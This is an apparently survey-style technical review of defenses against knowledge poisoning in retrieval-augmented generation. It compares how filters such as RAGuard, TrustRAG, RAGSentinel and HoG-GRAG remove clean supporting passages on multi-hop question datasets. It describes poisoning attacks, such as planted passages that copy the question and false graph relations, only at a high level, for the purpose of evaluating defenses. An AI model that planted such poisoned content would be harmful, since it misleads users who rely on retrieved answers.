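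The learned scorer came close to the first case. With shuffled padding, its AUC on the medical corpus was 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at the threshold in use. At a threshold that removed 5% of the clean passages, it would have missed only 32.1%. The scorer had learned to associate short passages with poison, so it gave lower scores to poison padded to normal length. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without document length, the miss rate on this poison fell from 98.8% to 2.6%.

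Resetting the threshold can catch some of the missed poison, but it also produces more false positives. When Kumar and Sahaym reset it using other clean questions, the miss rate for medical poison of normal length fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, and the false-positive rate rose by about 1.5 points. Resetting the threshold couldn't help once they had both padded the poison and removed the copied question, because the scorer then ranked poisoned passages above clean ones only about half the time (AUC 0.503).

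A filter can also have a high AUC and still remove a particular kind of clean passage. Suppose we add one poisoned passage to the 20 that MuSiQue supplies with a two-hop question. A filter scores the two supporting passages as more suspicious than the poisoned one, and the 18 distractors as less suspicious. The AUC is $18/20 = 0.90$, but any threshold that catches the poisoned passage also removes both supporting passages.

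TrustRAG, RAGDefender and the contradiction filter have no AUC because they only decide which passages to keep. Their users have to rely on the false-positive rate at the default settings.

### What 21 published evaluations reported

Of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 omitted that rate, and only one reported a ranking measure such as AUC.

The number 12 depends on borderline cases. Their table marks eight evaluations "yes", ten "no" and three in between, so two of those three must be among the 12. RAGDefender's paper reports how often the defense misgrouped passages, but only on Natural Questions. DRS sets a target rate but doesn't measure the actual rate on separate data, and RobustRAG doesn't classify passages as clean or poisoned.

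A "yes" can also stand for different measures. AV Filter has a "yes" for reporting a false-positive rate, but its figures are for sets that lose at least one passage. TriShieldRAG has a "no", although Mohanty and colleagues counted the questions for which the second retrieval discarded a clean passage.

The survey doesn't record whether each evaluation counted supporting passages separately, though that count matters most for multi-hop questions. Most of the papers used about 100 target questions per dataset, enough to detect a filter that removes a third of the evidence but too few to measure a removal rate of 1% or 2% precisely.

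### HotpotQA compared with single-hop questions

Cheng and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of false-positive rates on multi-hop and mostly single-hop questions. They tested four filters on 100 target questions each from Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA. The "windowed" perplexity filter is a variant of the plain one. The table gives the percentage of clean passages removed, first with no attack and then under PoisonedRAG.

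| Filter | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 4.3 / 2.8 | 2.5 / 3.9 | 6.3 / 9.9 |
| TrustRAG | 20.5 / 55.2 | 47.2 / 67.3 | 33.1 / 68.6 |
| Perplexity | 19.7 / 69.7 | 20.5 / 39.6 | 21.7 / 70.4 |
| Windowed perplexity | 13.6 / 20.4 | 12.4 / 19.7 | 8.5 / 19.3 |

HotpotQA is often worse, but not always. With no attack, it had the highest rate for RAGuard and plain perplexity, a middle rate for TrustRAG and the lowest for windowed perplexity. Cheng and colleagues also tested three other attacks. Across all five conditions and four filters, HotpotQA had the highest rate in 12 of 20 comparisons. We would expect about seven if the dataset made no difference, but the comparisons share questions and passages, so this is weak evidence that it does.

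Even if a filter removed clean passages at the same rate on both datasets, it would do more harm on HotpotQA, where a question needs two passages. At RAGuard's rates with no attack, a fact found in one passage would survive 95.7% of the time on Natural Questions, and both passages of a two-hop chain would survive 88% of the time on HotpotQA. For TrustRAG, the figures are 80% and 45%. These estimates assume that the filters remove supporting passages as often as other clean ones and that the errors are independent.

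RAGuard might remove bridge passages more often than that. One of its tests checks for passages that are unusually similar to the question, and bridge passages tend to be the most similar.

To make up for removals, RAGuard starts with 15 passages and gives the generator the five highest-ranked ones that remain. The replacement may well repeat the lost fact on a single-hop question, but a passage from further down the ranking is unlikely to contain the same link on a two-hop question. Cheng and colleagues write that the clean text RAGuard removes is generally irrelevant or of low quality, but they don't report how many supporting passages it removed. They rely on answer accuracy, which was at least 99.8% on all three datasets without an attack. That is surprisingly high, since Zou and colleagues' undefended system reached 70% on Natural Questions and 80% on HotpotQA, though with a different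 generator.

RAGuard's published rates also have two internal problems. The first is the similarity threshold, which Cheng and colleagues say they set at the 97.5th percentile of 1,000 random passages. In a corpus of 2.7 million, about 67,000 passages would exceed that threshold, almost certainly including all 15 that the retriever returns, so the test as described would remove nearly every retrieved passage. Kumar and Sahaym avoided this by setting their version's threshold from clean passages retrieved for other questions.

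The second problem is that RAGuard's false-positive rate rose when Cheng and colleagues dropped its test for very high perplexity. On HotpotQA under PoisonedRAG, the rate rose from 9.9% to 43.1%. On Natural Questions, it rose from 2.8% to 40.0%. RAGuard removes a passage if any one of its tests flags it, so with fixed thresholds, dropping a test should never increase removals. They may have changed the thresholds as well, but they don't report doing so. Until someone explains these figures, the rates of 6.5% to 11.5% from Kumar and Sahaym are probably a better guide to what RAGuard removes, although they don't cover multi-hop questions.

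TrustRAG's rates also differ widely between the two papers. On Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, Cheng and colleagues measured 55.2%, while Kumar and Sahaym measured 14.9%. The attacks and candidate sets differed, but another likely reason is that Kumar and Sahaym ran only the first stage. Cheng and colleagues describe a further assessment after clustering, which suggests they included the second stage, where the generator drops passages it classifies as irrelevant. Each distractor it drops counts as a false positive, even though it isn't needed to answer the question. TrustRAG's 68.6% on HotpotQA could therefore include many harmless removals as well as lost answer passages.

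## What answers lose when a supporting passage is removed

A system can still answer correctly after a filter removes a supporting passage. Suppose the filter removes the Shirley Temple passage from the set for the Corliss Archer question. The generator might decline to answer. It might guess from the remaining passages, perhaps naming one of the offices that the distractors describe. Or it might answer correctly because it learned in training that Temple was Chief of Protocol.

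Guessing is easier if the filter removes the film's passage instead. Temple's passage still lists the right government position, and she may be the only woman in the retrieved passages who held one. A generator could pick her without evidence that she played Corliss Archer.

### How memory hides lost evidence

Clean accuracy counts a refusal and a false answer as the same error, although a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. It also gives full credit when the model answers from memory, so the score can stay the same even after a supporting passage is removed.

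Let $b$ be the share of questions for which the filter breaks the chain of evidence. Let $a_1$ be the generator's accuracy when the chain is complete and $a_0$ its accuracy when a link is missing. If removing distractors has no effect, the filter lowers accuracy by

$$b\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

Zhou and colleagues' TrustRAG results give rough values for HotpotQA. GPT-4o answered 82% of the questions with retrieval and 64% without it, while Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% and 38%. A filter that removes a fifth of clean passages at random breaks 36% of two-hop chains. By the formula, that would lower GPT-4o's score by about 6 points and Llama's by about 12. A filter that breaks 10% of chains would lower their scores by about 2 and 3 points, or two or three questions in a typical test of 100.

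When one supporting passage is missing, the remaining passages can help a model guess or mislead it, so this case differs somewhat from answering with no passages at all. The screening by Meng and colleagues comes closer to testing this case. The models could answer 62% of the HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions with at least one supporting passage missing. For many questions in the full datasets, a filter could therefore remove a supporting passage without changing the score.

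Memory helps much less with questions about a company's internal documents, where $a_0$ could be close to zero. If the generator answered 80% of such questions correctly with complete evidence, a filter that broke 36% of the chains would lower accuracy by about 29 percentage points.

### Deleting sentences from the evidence

The most direct way to measure the loss is to delete part of the evidence and ask the same question again. Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?* with 676 questions from HotpotQA and 660 from 2WikiMultihopQA. They used only questions whose supporting text GPT-4o judged complete, then removed, one at a time, sentences that mentioned the people or things named in the question until GPT-4o judged the text incomplete. This cut the supporting text from about four sentences to two.

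They also mixed in text that resembled the question but didn't help answer it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the deletion, first with no added text and then with added text making up 75% of the context.

| Model | HotpotQA, none added | HotpotQA, 75% irrelevant | 2WikiMultihopQA, none added | 2WikiMultihopQA, 75% irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 → 77.9 | 88.9 → 65.7 | 97.4 → 74.1 | 95.4 → 58.4 |
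| GPT-4 | 93.5 → 83.4 | 91.2 → 80.1 | 93.7 → 67.7 | 95.9 → 64.9 |
| Llama2-13B | 89.9 → 87.1 | 85.8 → 79.5 | 96.5 → 95.3 | 90.9 → 86.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 92.5 → 76.8 | 90.5 → 69.8 | 95.7 → 79.5 | 93.1 → 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.8 → 71.3 | 88.0 → 37.3 | 90.7 → 53.1 | 91.9 → 22.2 |

With no irrelevant text added, deleting part of the evidence lowered accuracy by an average of 12 points on HotpotQA and 21 on 2WikiMultihopQA. With 75% irrelevant text, the losses rose to 22 and 33 points. When the evidence was complete, the irrelevant text lowered average accuracy by only one or two points. Irrelevant text therefore seems to do much more harm when evidence is missing, and a filter that removes a supporting passage usually leaves some irrelevant text behind.

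All the models except Qwen still answered most of these questions correctly after the deletion, probably in part because the procedure targeted sentences about things the question names and exempted the answer. This deletion is more like losing a bridge passage than an answer passage, so a model could often still find the right answer in the remaining text.

A smaller test comes closer to removing the answer. Chang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the HotpotQA evidence to remove the kind of information the question asks for, such as a location, and leave the rest. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 59.9%, compared with 77.9% after the sentence deletion, so removing answer passages may reduce accuracy more than removing bridge passages. But the rewritten text could still hint at the answer, and Chang and colleagues didn't test the models without any text, so the 59.9% may reflect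 those hints as well as the model's memory.

Llama2-13B, the smallest of the open models, lost 1 to 6 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-32B lost up to 70. Llama may have guessed from the remaining passages, while Qwen may have declined to answer when it couldn't find a complete chain of evidence. If so, Qwen's behaviour would be safer despite its far lower score. Chang and colleagues don't report counts of refusals or false answers, so this explanation is speculative.

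They repeated the deletion on a single-hop dataset with GPT-3.5, and the loss shrank from 19 points to 13 as the share of irrelevant text rose from zero to 75%. On both multi-hop datasets, the loss grew. Perhaps the added text sometimes repeated the deleted fact, which is more likely for a single well-known fact than for a particular link in a chain. The single-hop result comes from one model and one dataset, but it fits the calculation that repeated facts survive filtering better than chains do.

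### Missing evidence and remaining poison

Filters also miss some poisoned passages, so the generator may have to answer with a supporting passage missing and a false claim present. Chang and colleagues added statements that contradicted the correct evidence. When these made up 75% of the context, the five models correctly answered an average of 77% of HotpotQA questions with complete evidence and 60% after a supporting passage was deleted. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the figures were 73% and 44%. Removing a clean passage can thus make the poisoned passages that a filter misses more harmful.

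When only a quarter of the context was false, GPT-4's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA with incomplete evidence unexpectedly rose from 67.7% to 86.0%. A statement written to contradict a deleted sentence may have restored the link that the sentence contained. For at least some questions, therefore, less evidence was probably missing than Chang and colleagues intended.

### One generator, seven ways of choosing passages

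Chang and colleagues chose which sentences to delete, but a filter makes its own choice. Kumar measured the effect on answers by giving the same generator passages chosen in seven ways:

- **No filter.** The generator receives the five passages most similar to the question.
- **Top two.** It receives the two most similar passages.
- **Reranker.** A model trained to judge relevance picks two passages.
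- **Per-passage gate.** An entailment model checks each passage separately, with the results described earlier.
- **Pair search.** The entailment model scores all ten pairs that the five passages can form, and the best pair goes to the generator.
- **Anchored pair.** The most similar passage is fixed as the first of the pair, and the entailment model picks the passage that best completes it.
- **Oracle.** The generator receives only the supporting passages, which a real system couldn't identify.

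Kumar generated answers with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and scored them by exact match, the percentage identical to the reference answer after minor clean-up. He used 500 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and 259 from MuSiQue. He limited the MuSiQue questions to two hops because a pair of passages can't hold a longer chain.

The first row of the table gives the score without a filter, and the other rows give the change from that score. The percentage after each figure is the share of supporting passages that reached the generator. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

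| Selection | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 47.0 (92%) | 34.0 (87%) | 20.9 (74%) |
| Oracle | +8.0* (100%) | +8.2* (100%) | +20.1* (100%) |
| Reranker | +0.8 (86%) | +0.2 (74%) | −3.1 (60%) |
| Top two | −6.2* (77%) | +0.6 (70%) | −3.9 (54%) |
| Anchored pair | −1.2 (76%) | −1.4 (61%) | −6.6* (51%) |
| Pair search | −2.6 (68%) | −1.6 (46%) | −7.3* (41%) |
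| Per-passage gate | −13.4* (46%) | −6.2* (42%) | −11.2* (35%) |

The gate had the lowest score in every column, below no filter on all three datasets. Only the oracle did significantly better than no filter. Removing distractors can therefore help, but none of the usable methods removed them accurately enough to benefit. On MuSiQue, part of the oracle's large gain came from restoring supporting passages that the retriever had missed.

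Kumar tested significance with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one system answers correctly and the other doesn't. On HotpotQA, the gate lost 98 correct answers and gained 31 compared with the unfiltered system. If the gate made no difference, the probability of a split this uneven would be below 0.1%, after correction for multiple comparisons. The probability was also below 0.1% on MuSiQue (38 lost, 9 gained), and it was 2.5% on 2WikiMultihopQA (73 lost, 42 gained).

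The net change understates how many answers the gate changed. The unfiltered system answered 235 HotpotQA questions correctly, and the gate made 42% of those answers wrong. On MuSiQue, it made 38 of 54 correct answers wrong, or 70%. Other answers went from wrong to right, either because removing distractors helped or because a small model's answers change somewhat unpredictably when its context changes.

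This is the clearest evidence that filtering harms multi-hop answers, because the generator stayed the same and only the passages changed.

### When the evidence goes but the score stays

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the pair search let through only 46% of the supporting passages, compared with 87% without a filter. But accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. Judged by accuracy alone, the method would seem almost harmless.

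A generator may still answer correctly without a supporting passage, likely because it has memorized the answer or because the type of question makes the answer easy to guess. Kumar's 2WikiMultihopQA sample contains 138 comparison questions and about 119 more that appear to be bridge-comparison questions. Many of these have only two possible answers, so a generator with no evidence could guess right half the time.

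The gate's results also include answers given without a complete chain. The gate passed on an average of 1.2 passages per question. If it always kept at least one, at most a fifth of the questions received two or more, and the rest received one. The system still answered 33.6% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Even if it answered every question with two or more passages correctly, about 14 of those 33.6 percentage points would have to come from questions with only one. The generator must have answered those from memory, by guessing or by using a shortcut.

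The share of supporting passages kept doesn't fully predict accuracy either. On HotpotQA, the top-two method kept 77% and the anchored pair 76%, but the anchored pair scored five points higher. The anchored pair may have kept more answer passages, since the two passages most similar to the question will often include the bridge passage and a distractor. But the margins of error overlap, and Kumar doesn't report how many passages of each kind reached the generator.

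The entailment model had a good AUC on pairs (0.811), but this didn't guarantee good answers, because a selector passes on only its first choice. That choice was the correct pair 44.4% of the time and contained at least one supporting passage 92.2% of the time, so in 47.8% of cases the generator got only one of the two supporting passages.

### Whether the gate was worst in every test

Kumar repeated the comparison with generators of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The table shows how far the gate fell below the best of the other usable methods, which exclude the oracle.

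| Dataset | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −4.6 | −14.2 | −19.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.0 | −6.8 | −13.6 |
| MuSiQue, two-hop | −1.9 | −11.2 | −8.1 |

The gate ranked last of the seven methods in eight of nine combinations of dataset and generator, and it was significantly worse than no filter in the three combinations Kumar tested for significance. His preprint claims more than this. In the abstract, he describes the gate as "significantly worse than not filtering at all in every cell", and elsewhere he calls it the worst of the seven methods in every cell. His caption to these figures notes one exception, which must be 2WikiMultihopQA with the smallest generator, where the gate tied with the best usable method. He also writes that nothing is distinguishable at that size. The significance tests he reports against unfiltered retrieval cover only the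 1.5-billion-parameter generator with one prompt.

Kumar concludes that the penalty grows with the generator's capability, because a better model could have used the deleted evidence. The penalty does grow on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, but on MuSiQue it fell from 11.2 to 8.1 points between the two larger models, a difference of only eight questions.

Much of the growth in lost correct answers from the smallest model to the next is because the smallest had few to lose. Given only the supporting passages, it answered 10.8% of HotpotQA questions and 7.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly.

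We shouldn't extend this trend to much larger models. A more capable generator makes better use of complete evidence, which raises $a_1$, but it has also memorized more facts, which raises $a_0$. The penalty grows only if $a_1$ rises faster than $a_0$. In Zhou and colleagues' HotpotQA results, retrieval added 33 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 18 for GPT-4o, so a broken chain could lower GPT-4o's score less. In Chang and colleagues' test with no added text, GPT-4 lost less than GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA but slightly more on 2WikiMultihopQA.

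Kumar also tried a second prompt. The gate still came last on all three datasets, so its failure doesn't seem to depend on one wording. But changing the prompt alone lowered the scores by 8 to 10 points, about as much as many of the filters did. When a published defense changes both the passages and the prompt, readers therefore can't tell from its clean accuracy which change caused a loss.

### Clean accuracy of six defenses

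*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared six defenses on the same 100 clean questions per dataset, with ten retrieved passages per question. The table averages the results over three generators (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). The first row gives accuracy without a defense, and the other rows give the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Defense | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
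|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
| RobustRAG | −8.0 | −1.0 | −17.7 |
| InstructRAG | +4.0 | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| AstuteRAG | +0.3 | +0.7 | −4.3 |
| TrustRAG | +2.3 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| CrAM | −2.7 | −3.3 | −3.0 |
| RAGSentinel | −5.0 | −5.7 | −7.3 |

Five of the six defenses, all but CrAM, did worse on HotpotQA than on either of the other datasets. Most of the gaps are a few points, similar to the 4.1 points that AV Filter lost on HotpotQA. With 100 questions, gaps this small could be due to chance, but the pattern is what we would expect if defenses reduce accuracy more on multi-hop questions.

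Three of these defenses, InstructRAG, CrAM and RobustRAG, don't delete passages. InstructRAG has the generator explain how the passages support an answer, and CrAM reduces the generator's attention to passages with low credibility scores. RobustRAG reads the passages separately and then combines the answers, so its loss of 17.7 points on HotpotQA must come from the separate reading or from the way it combines the answers. This is the unconfounded test that Kim and colleagues' comparison lacked, and it supports the argument that linked facts are hard to use one passage at a time.

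The average loss of 17.7 points may be somewhat too high, however. With Llama, RobustRAG scored 55% on clean HotpotQA questions and 64% to 68% under three attacks. A planted false passage shouldn't make correct answers more common, so the clean figure was probably unusually low. Using 65% instead would reduce the average loss to about 14 points, still well above the loss on Natural Questions.

TrustRAG lost 2 to 5 points on HotpotQA with every generator in these tests, although the full system lost none in Zhou and colleagues' tests. With Llama-3.1-8B, which both papers used, it lost 5 points in these tests but gained 3 in Zhou and colleagues'. TrustRAG both deletes passages and consults the generator's memory, so these results don't show how much each contributed to the change.

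### Half of the passages removed from every set

RAGSentinel, Quan and colleagues' own defense, uses a separate encoder to measure how each passage changes the encoder's internal state after it reads the question. After subtracting the average change, it ranks passages by their distance from the majority and removes those beyond a cutoff. It then passes on only the closest half, so the generator receives at most five of ten passages.

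Quan and colleagues report false-positive rates of 1% to 3% on HotpotQA, but these cover only the passages beyond the cutoff. With nine clean passages and one poisoned, at least four clean ones never reach the generator, a rate of at least 44%. With no attack, the rate is at least 50%.

If RAGSentinel picked five of ten passages at random, it would keep both supporting passages only 22% of the time, but its average loss on HotpotQA was 7.3 points. Either it kept supporting passages much more often than chance, or the generators often answered without them. Quan and colleagues don't report how many supporting passages it kept.

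In one RAGSentinel example, the question asks which station broadcast an episode of the series that Max Mutchnick and David Kohan created. RAGSentinel kept the useful passages that linked the episode to NBC and the two men to "Will & Grace". But it ranked an irrelevant passage about an educational video on teenage love closest to the majority.

With RAGSentinel's filter, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 2 points for Qwen, 5 for Mistral and 15 for Llama. RAGSentinel doesn't use the generator to choose passages, so all three models should have received the same ones for each question. The same loss of passages can therefore look negligible or serious, depending on which generator a researcher tests.

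The prompt, which instructs the generator not to copy claims that are isolated or inconsistent with reliable knowledge, may have contributed to the loss. On a multi-hop question, each fact often appears in only one passage, so a model that followed this instruction might reject a correct fact that the answer depends on. It is unclear whether the undefended system used the same prompt. If it didn't, the loss could come from the removed passages, the prompt or both.

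### Choosing passages separately from combining them

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a better way to separate these effects. The method retrieves eight passages and forms every possible group of three. It represents each group as a vector and finds the smallest region, centred on one group, that contains more than half of the groups. It keeps the three passages in the central group and averages their vectors into a single representation for the generator. In a second version, the generator reads the three passages as text. Comparing this text version with no defense measures the effect of choosing passages, and comparing the two versions measures the effect of averaging.

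The table shows clean accuracy in percent. It also includes RAGForensics, which uses a language model to judge and filter retrieved texts in several rounds.

| Defense | Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 55 | 67 | 55 |
| PRA-RAG, text | 57 | 50 | 54 | 49 |
| PRA-RAG, averaged | 60 | 49 | 53 | 50 |
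| RobustRAG | 67 | 57 | 48 | 44 |
| InstructRAG | 38 | 30 | 33 | 31 |
| AstuteRAG | 48 | 35 | 50 | 34 |
| TrustRAG | 65 | 50 | 51 | 36 |
| RAGForensics | 41 | 45 | 60 | 51 |

When PRA-RAG chose three passages on HotpotQA, the score fell by 5 or 6 points. Averaging them changed the score by only 1 point in either direction, so nearly all of the loss seems to come from the removed passages. On Natural Questions, choosing passages lowered the score by a similar amount with Mistral (4 points) but by much more with Vicuna (13 points).

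That small loss on HotpotQA is surprising. Three passages picked at random from eight would include both supporting ones only 11% of the time. PRA-RAG instead favours groups that resemble the majority, but this rule doesn't ensure that linked supporting passages stay together. Many of the correct answers probably didn't depend on both passages. The averaged version makes this more plausible, because averaging three passages should lose most of their wording, yet the models answered about as well from the average as from the text.

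Even this separation is uncertain. A second table in the same paper gives PRA-RAG's clean accuracy on HotpotQA with Mistral as 38% instead of 49%, apparently with the same settings. If 38% is right, the loss is 17 points. Tan and colleagues don't explain the 11-point difference between the tables, which is larger than the effect of choosing passages.

InstructRAG can lower accuracy even though it doesn't delete any passages. With Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, its accuracy was 25 points below the undefended system's in Tan and colleagues' test, but only 2 points below in Quan and colleagues'. Tan and colleagues used a version that includes worked examples in the prompt, and their standard prompt allows the generator to reply "I don't know". More refusals could explain part of the gap, but Tan and colleagues don't report how often the models refused.

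RobustRAG's results conflict too. It had a large loss on HotpotQA in Quan and colleagues' test, but here its accuracy on that dataset rose by 2 points with Mistral and fell by 11 with Vicuna, less than Vicuna lost on Natural Questions. Choudhary and colleagues had also found higher scores on HotpotQA with RobustRAG than without a defense, though the models in their test probably answered from memory. These scores may depend as much on how often a model answers from memory when it can't use the passages as on the harm from reading the passages separately.

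The results for AstuteRAG and TrustRAG are more consistent. In both papers, both defenses lost more on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, averaged over the generators. Both compare the passages with what the generator learned in training, and Zhou and colleagues' results without retrieval suggest that this knowledge less often includes the answers to HotpotQA questions. Gaps in it could lead either defense to reject a correct passage or fail to replace a missing one. To distinguish these two causes, a researcher would have to give the generator the passages that each defense kept, with only the original prompt, and then restore the missing supporting passages.

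## Checking each passage against its own sub-question

A passage that looks irrelevant to a multi-hop question may fully answer one step of it. A filter could therefore split the question into sub-questions and judge each passage by the one it should answer. This makes clean passages that contain an answer much easier to recognize. But if a poisoned passage supplies a false answer to the first sub-question, the filter may reject the clean evidence for the next one.

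### The Shirley Temple question in two steps

A language model can split this question into "Who portrayed Corliss Archer in 'Kiss and Tell'?" and "What government position did #1 hold?", where #1 stands for the first answer. The filter turns each sub-question into a statement and looks for a passage that implies it:

| Step | Statement | Passage that implies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person portrayed Corliss Archer in "Kiss and Tell". | The film |
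| 2 | Shirley Temple held a government position. | Shirley Temple |

The film's passage names its star, so it implies the first statement on its own. The system then replaces #1 with "Shirley Temple". The passage about her shares no name with the original question, but it now matches both parts of the second statement. The passage on the sequel mentions Temple but none of her posts, and the one on the village accountant describes a post but doesn't mention her. Each check now needs only one passage, as in the single-hop questions on which Kumar's entailment score worked well.

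The second step works only if the system fills in the name. "What government position did she hold?" would match the distractors on government offices about as well as it would match Temple's passage. For this reason, DER-RAG, a method described in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026), writes the sub-questions of a bridge question one at a time. For comparison questions, which already name both subjects, it writes all the sub-questions at once.

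*Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) found that splitting the question into sub-questions sometimes helped a basic RAG system only slightly, and with one generator it lowered the score on MuSiQue. Splitting helped consistently when the system also rewrote each sub-question to include the entity it had found.

### Sub-questions on MuSiQue

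Kumar tested the idea on 500 questions from MuSiQue, which supplies sub-questions and marks the passage that supports each one. For each question, he took a later step, filled in the correct answers to the earlier steps, and measured how well the entailment score picked out the passage for that step. He also ran the test with sub-questions written by Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model.

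| Source of the statement | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original question | 0.546 |
| Qwen's sub-question, written from the question alone | 0.533 |
| Qwen's sub-question, written from the question and the top passage | 0.637 |
| MuSiQue's own sub-question | 0.840 |
| MuSiQue's own sub-question with its answer | 0.936 |

With 20 passages per question, an AUC of 0.546 means that about nine of the other 19 would typically outscore the right one, compared with about three at an AUC of 0.840. The improvement also held for longer chains, with AUCs of 0.848, 0.849 and 0.804 on two-, three- and four-hop questions.

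Sub-questions written by Qwen helped much less. When Qwen read only the original question, it couldn't identify the linking entity, so its sub-questions lacked it too. When it also read the passage most similar to the question, the AUC was 0.661 on the 389 questions where that passage was a supporting one. On the other 111, the AUC was 0.546, no better than using the original question.

The gain with the top passage was also limited to two-hop questions, where the AUC reached 0.710, compared with 0.556 on three-hop questions and 0.560 on four-hop ones. Kumar prompted for a single follow-up question, which is ambiguous when several steps remain. Writing one sub-question at a time might fix this, but he did not test it.

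Kumar calculates that Qwen achieves 31% of the possible gain in AUC. He divides Qwen's improvement of 0.091 by 0.294, the difference between the AUCs for the original question and MuSiQue's sub-questions. Elsewhere he gives the possible gain as 0.355, from a paired comparison, which would make Qwen's share 26%.

More text alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Kumar added text from the top passage to the original question, the AUC for answer passages rose by an average of 0.034, but on HotpotQA adding the full passage lowered it by 0.028. The wording of the statement also matters. With MuSiQue's sub-questions, the AUC was 0.840, compared with 0.779 in an earlier version of the test that put every sub-question into the template "The answer of [question] is something".

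The comparison omits an important baseline, embedding similarity to the filled-in sub-question. Similarity was as good as entailment on single-hop questions, so comparing vectors might give the same benefit without an entailment model.

Kumar never used the sub-question check to choose passages for a generator, although his title says that decomposition "repairs" filtering. His search over pairs of passages showed that a good AUC doesn't guarantee good answers.

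### Fixing one passage and testing the others

Kumar did run a cheaper method end to end, the "anchored pair" of the earlier comparison. It needs no sub-questions:

1. It takes the five passages most similar to the question and fixes the top one as the anchor.
2. It joins the anchor to each of the other four in turn.
3. The entailment model estimates how likely each joined text is to imply the statement made from the original question.
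4. The generator receives the pair with the highest score.

For the Shirley Temple question, the film's passage would probably be the anchor. It implies that the woman who played Corliss Archer held a government position when it is joined to Temple's passage, but not when it is joined to the passage on the village accountant. The method runs the entailment model four times, while a search over all pairs would run it ten times.

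The anchor was a supporting passage for 92.0% of HotpotQA questions, 96.8% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 77.8% of MuSiQue questions. But the answers were no better than with no filter, as the earlier comparison showed. On two-hop MuSiQue questions they were significantly worse, with 27 correct answers lost and 10 gained.

A two-hop chain needs two supporting passages, so it is incomplete if either the anchor or its partner is the wrong passage. An unfiltered generator, by contrast, reads all five passages.

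An attack would probably make this worse, although Kumar's tests had no attacker. A PoisonedRAG passage contains a copy of the question, so it would often become the anchor. The method would then select the clean passage that best fits the false claim.

### Checking a knowledge graph hop by hop

*Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) tests step-by-step checking against an attacker. Its defense, HoG-GRAG, protects GraphRAG systems, which turn a corpus into a knowledge graph of entities joined by relations. For each question, such a system retrieves a subgraph, the part of the graph that seems relevant. An attacker can add false relations to the graph by planting text in the corpus. The tests follow an attack from *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) that adds false relations but leaves the true ones in place.

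To detect an attack, a small language model works through the sub-questions in order and lists every answer that the subgraph supports. If there is exactly one answer, HoG-GRAG fills it into the next sub-question. If there is none, or more than one, it flags the question and starts a repair:

1. It answers each sub-question from the subgraph, keeps the first answer with its evidence, and saves any other candidates.
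2. If the subgraph gives no answer, it searches the full graph and adds only the evidence for the answer it chooses.
3. If the full graph gives no answer either, it returns to the last saved candidate and removes the evidence added since then. If it has saved none, it repeats the previous step using the full graph.
4. Once every sub-question has an answer, it keeps the evidence for those answers and prunes all other entities and relations.

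If several answers remain for the last sub-question, HoG-GRAG picks the one whose evidence overlaps most with that of the earlier steps.

Suppose an attacker adds a relation saying that another actress portrayed Corliss Archer in the film. The first sub-question then has two answers, so HoG-GRAG flags it. If the repair tries the false name first, it may find no government post for that actress. In that case, it returns to Shirley Temple, finds her posts, and drops the false relation. A later step can expose an error in an earlier one. A filter that checks each passage once can't catch errors this way.

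A clean question can also have several answers at one step. Temple held more than one government post, so the second sub-question could trigger a flag without any attack.

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested HoG-GRAG on HotpotQA and MuSiQue with two GraphRAG programs, Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG. Each test used 300 poisoned questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. It also used 300 clean questions that the undefended system had answered correctly. The table gives percentages.

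| Program and dataset | Poisoned, flagged | Flagged, corrected | All poisoned, corrected | Clean, flagged | Clean, still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, MuSiQue | 82.7 | 72.6 | 60.0 | 7.7 | 98.3 |
| Microsoft, HotpotQA | 79.7 | 84.5 | 67.3 | 6.3 | 99.0 |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 77.3 | 69.8 | 54.0 | 9.3 | 97.7 |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 70.7 | 61.3 | 43.3 | 8.0 | 98.7 |

The recovery rates of 61% to 85% work only as shares of the flagged questions, although the paper presents them as shares of all the poisoned questions. For instance, the published 84.52% is 202 of 239 flagged questions, and no whole number of the 300 poisoned questions gives that percentage. If the unflagged questions stayed wrong, HoG-GRAG corrected 43% to 67% of all the poisoned questions.

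The repair shrank the subgraphs to 19–37% of their original size and removed 66–92% of the poisoned entities and relations. It also removes clean distractors, which does no harm as long as the evidence for every step remains.

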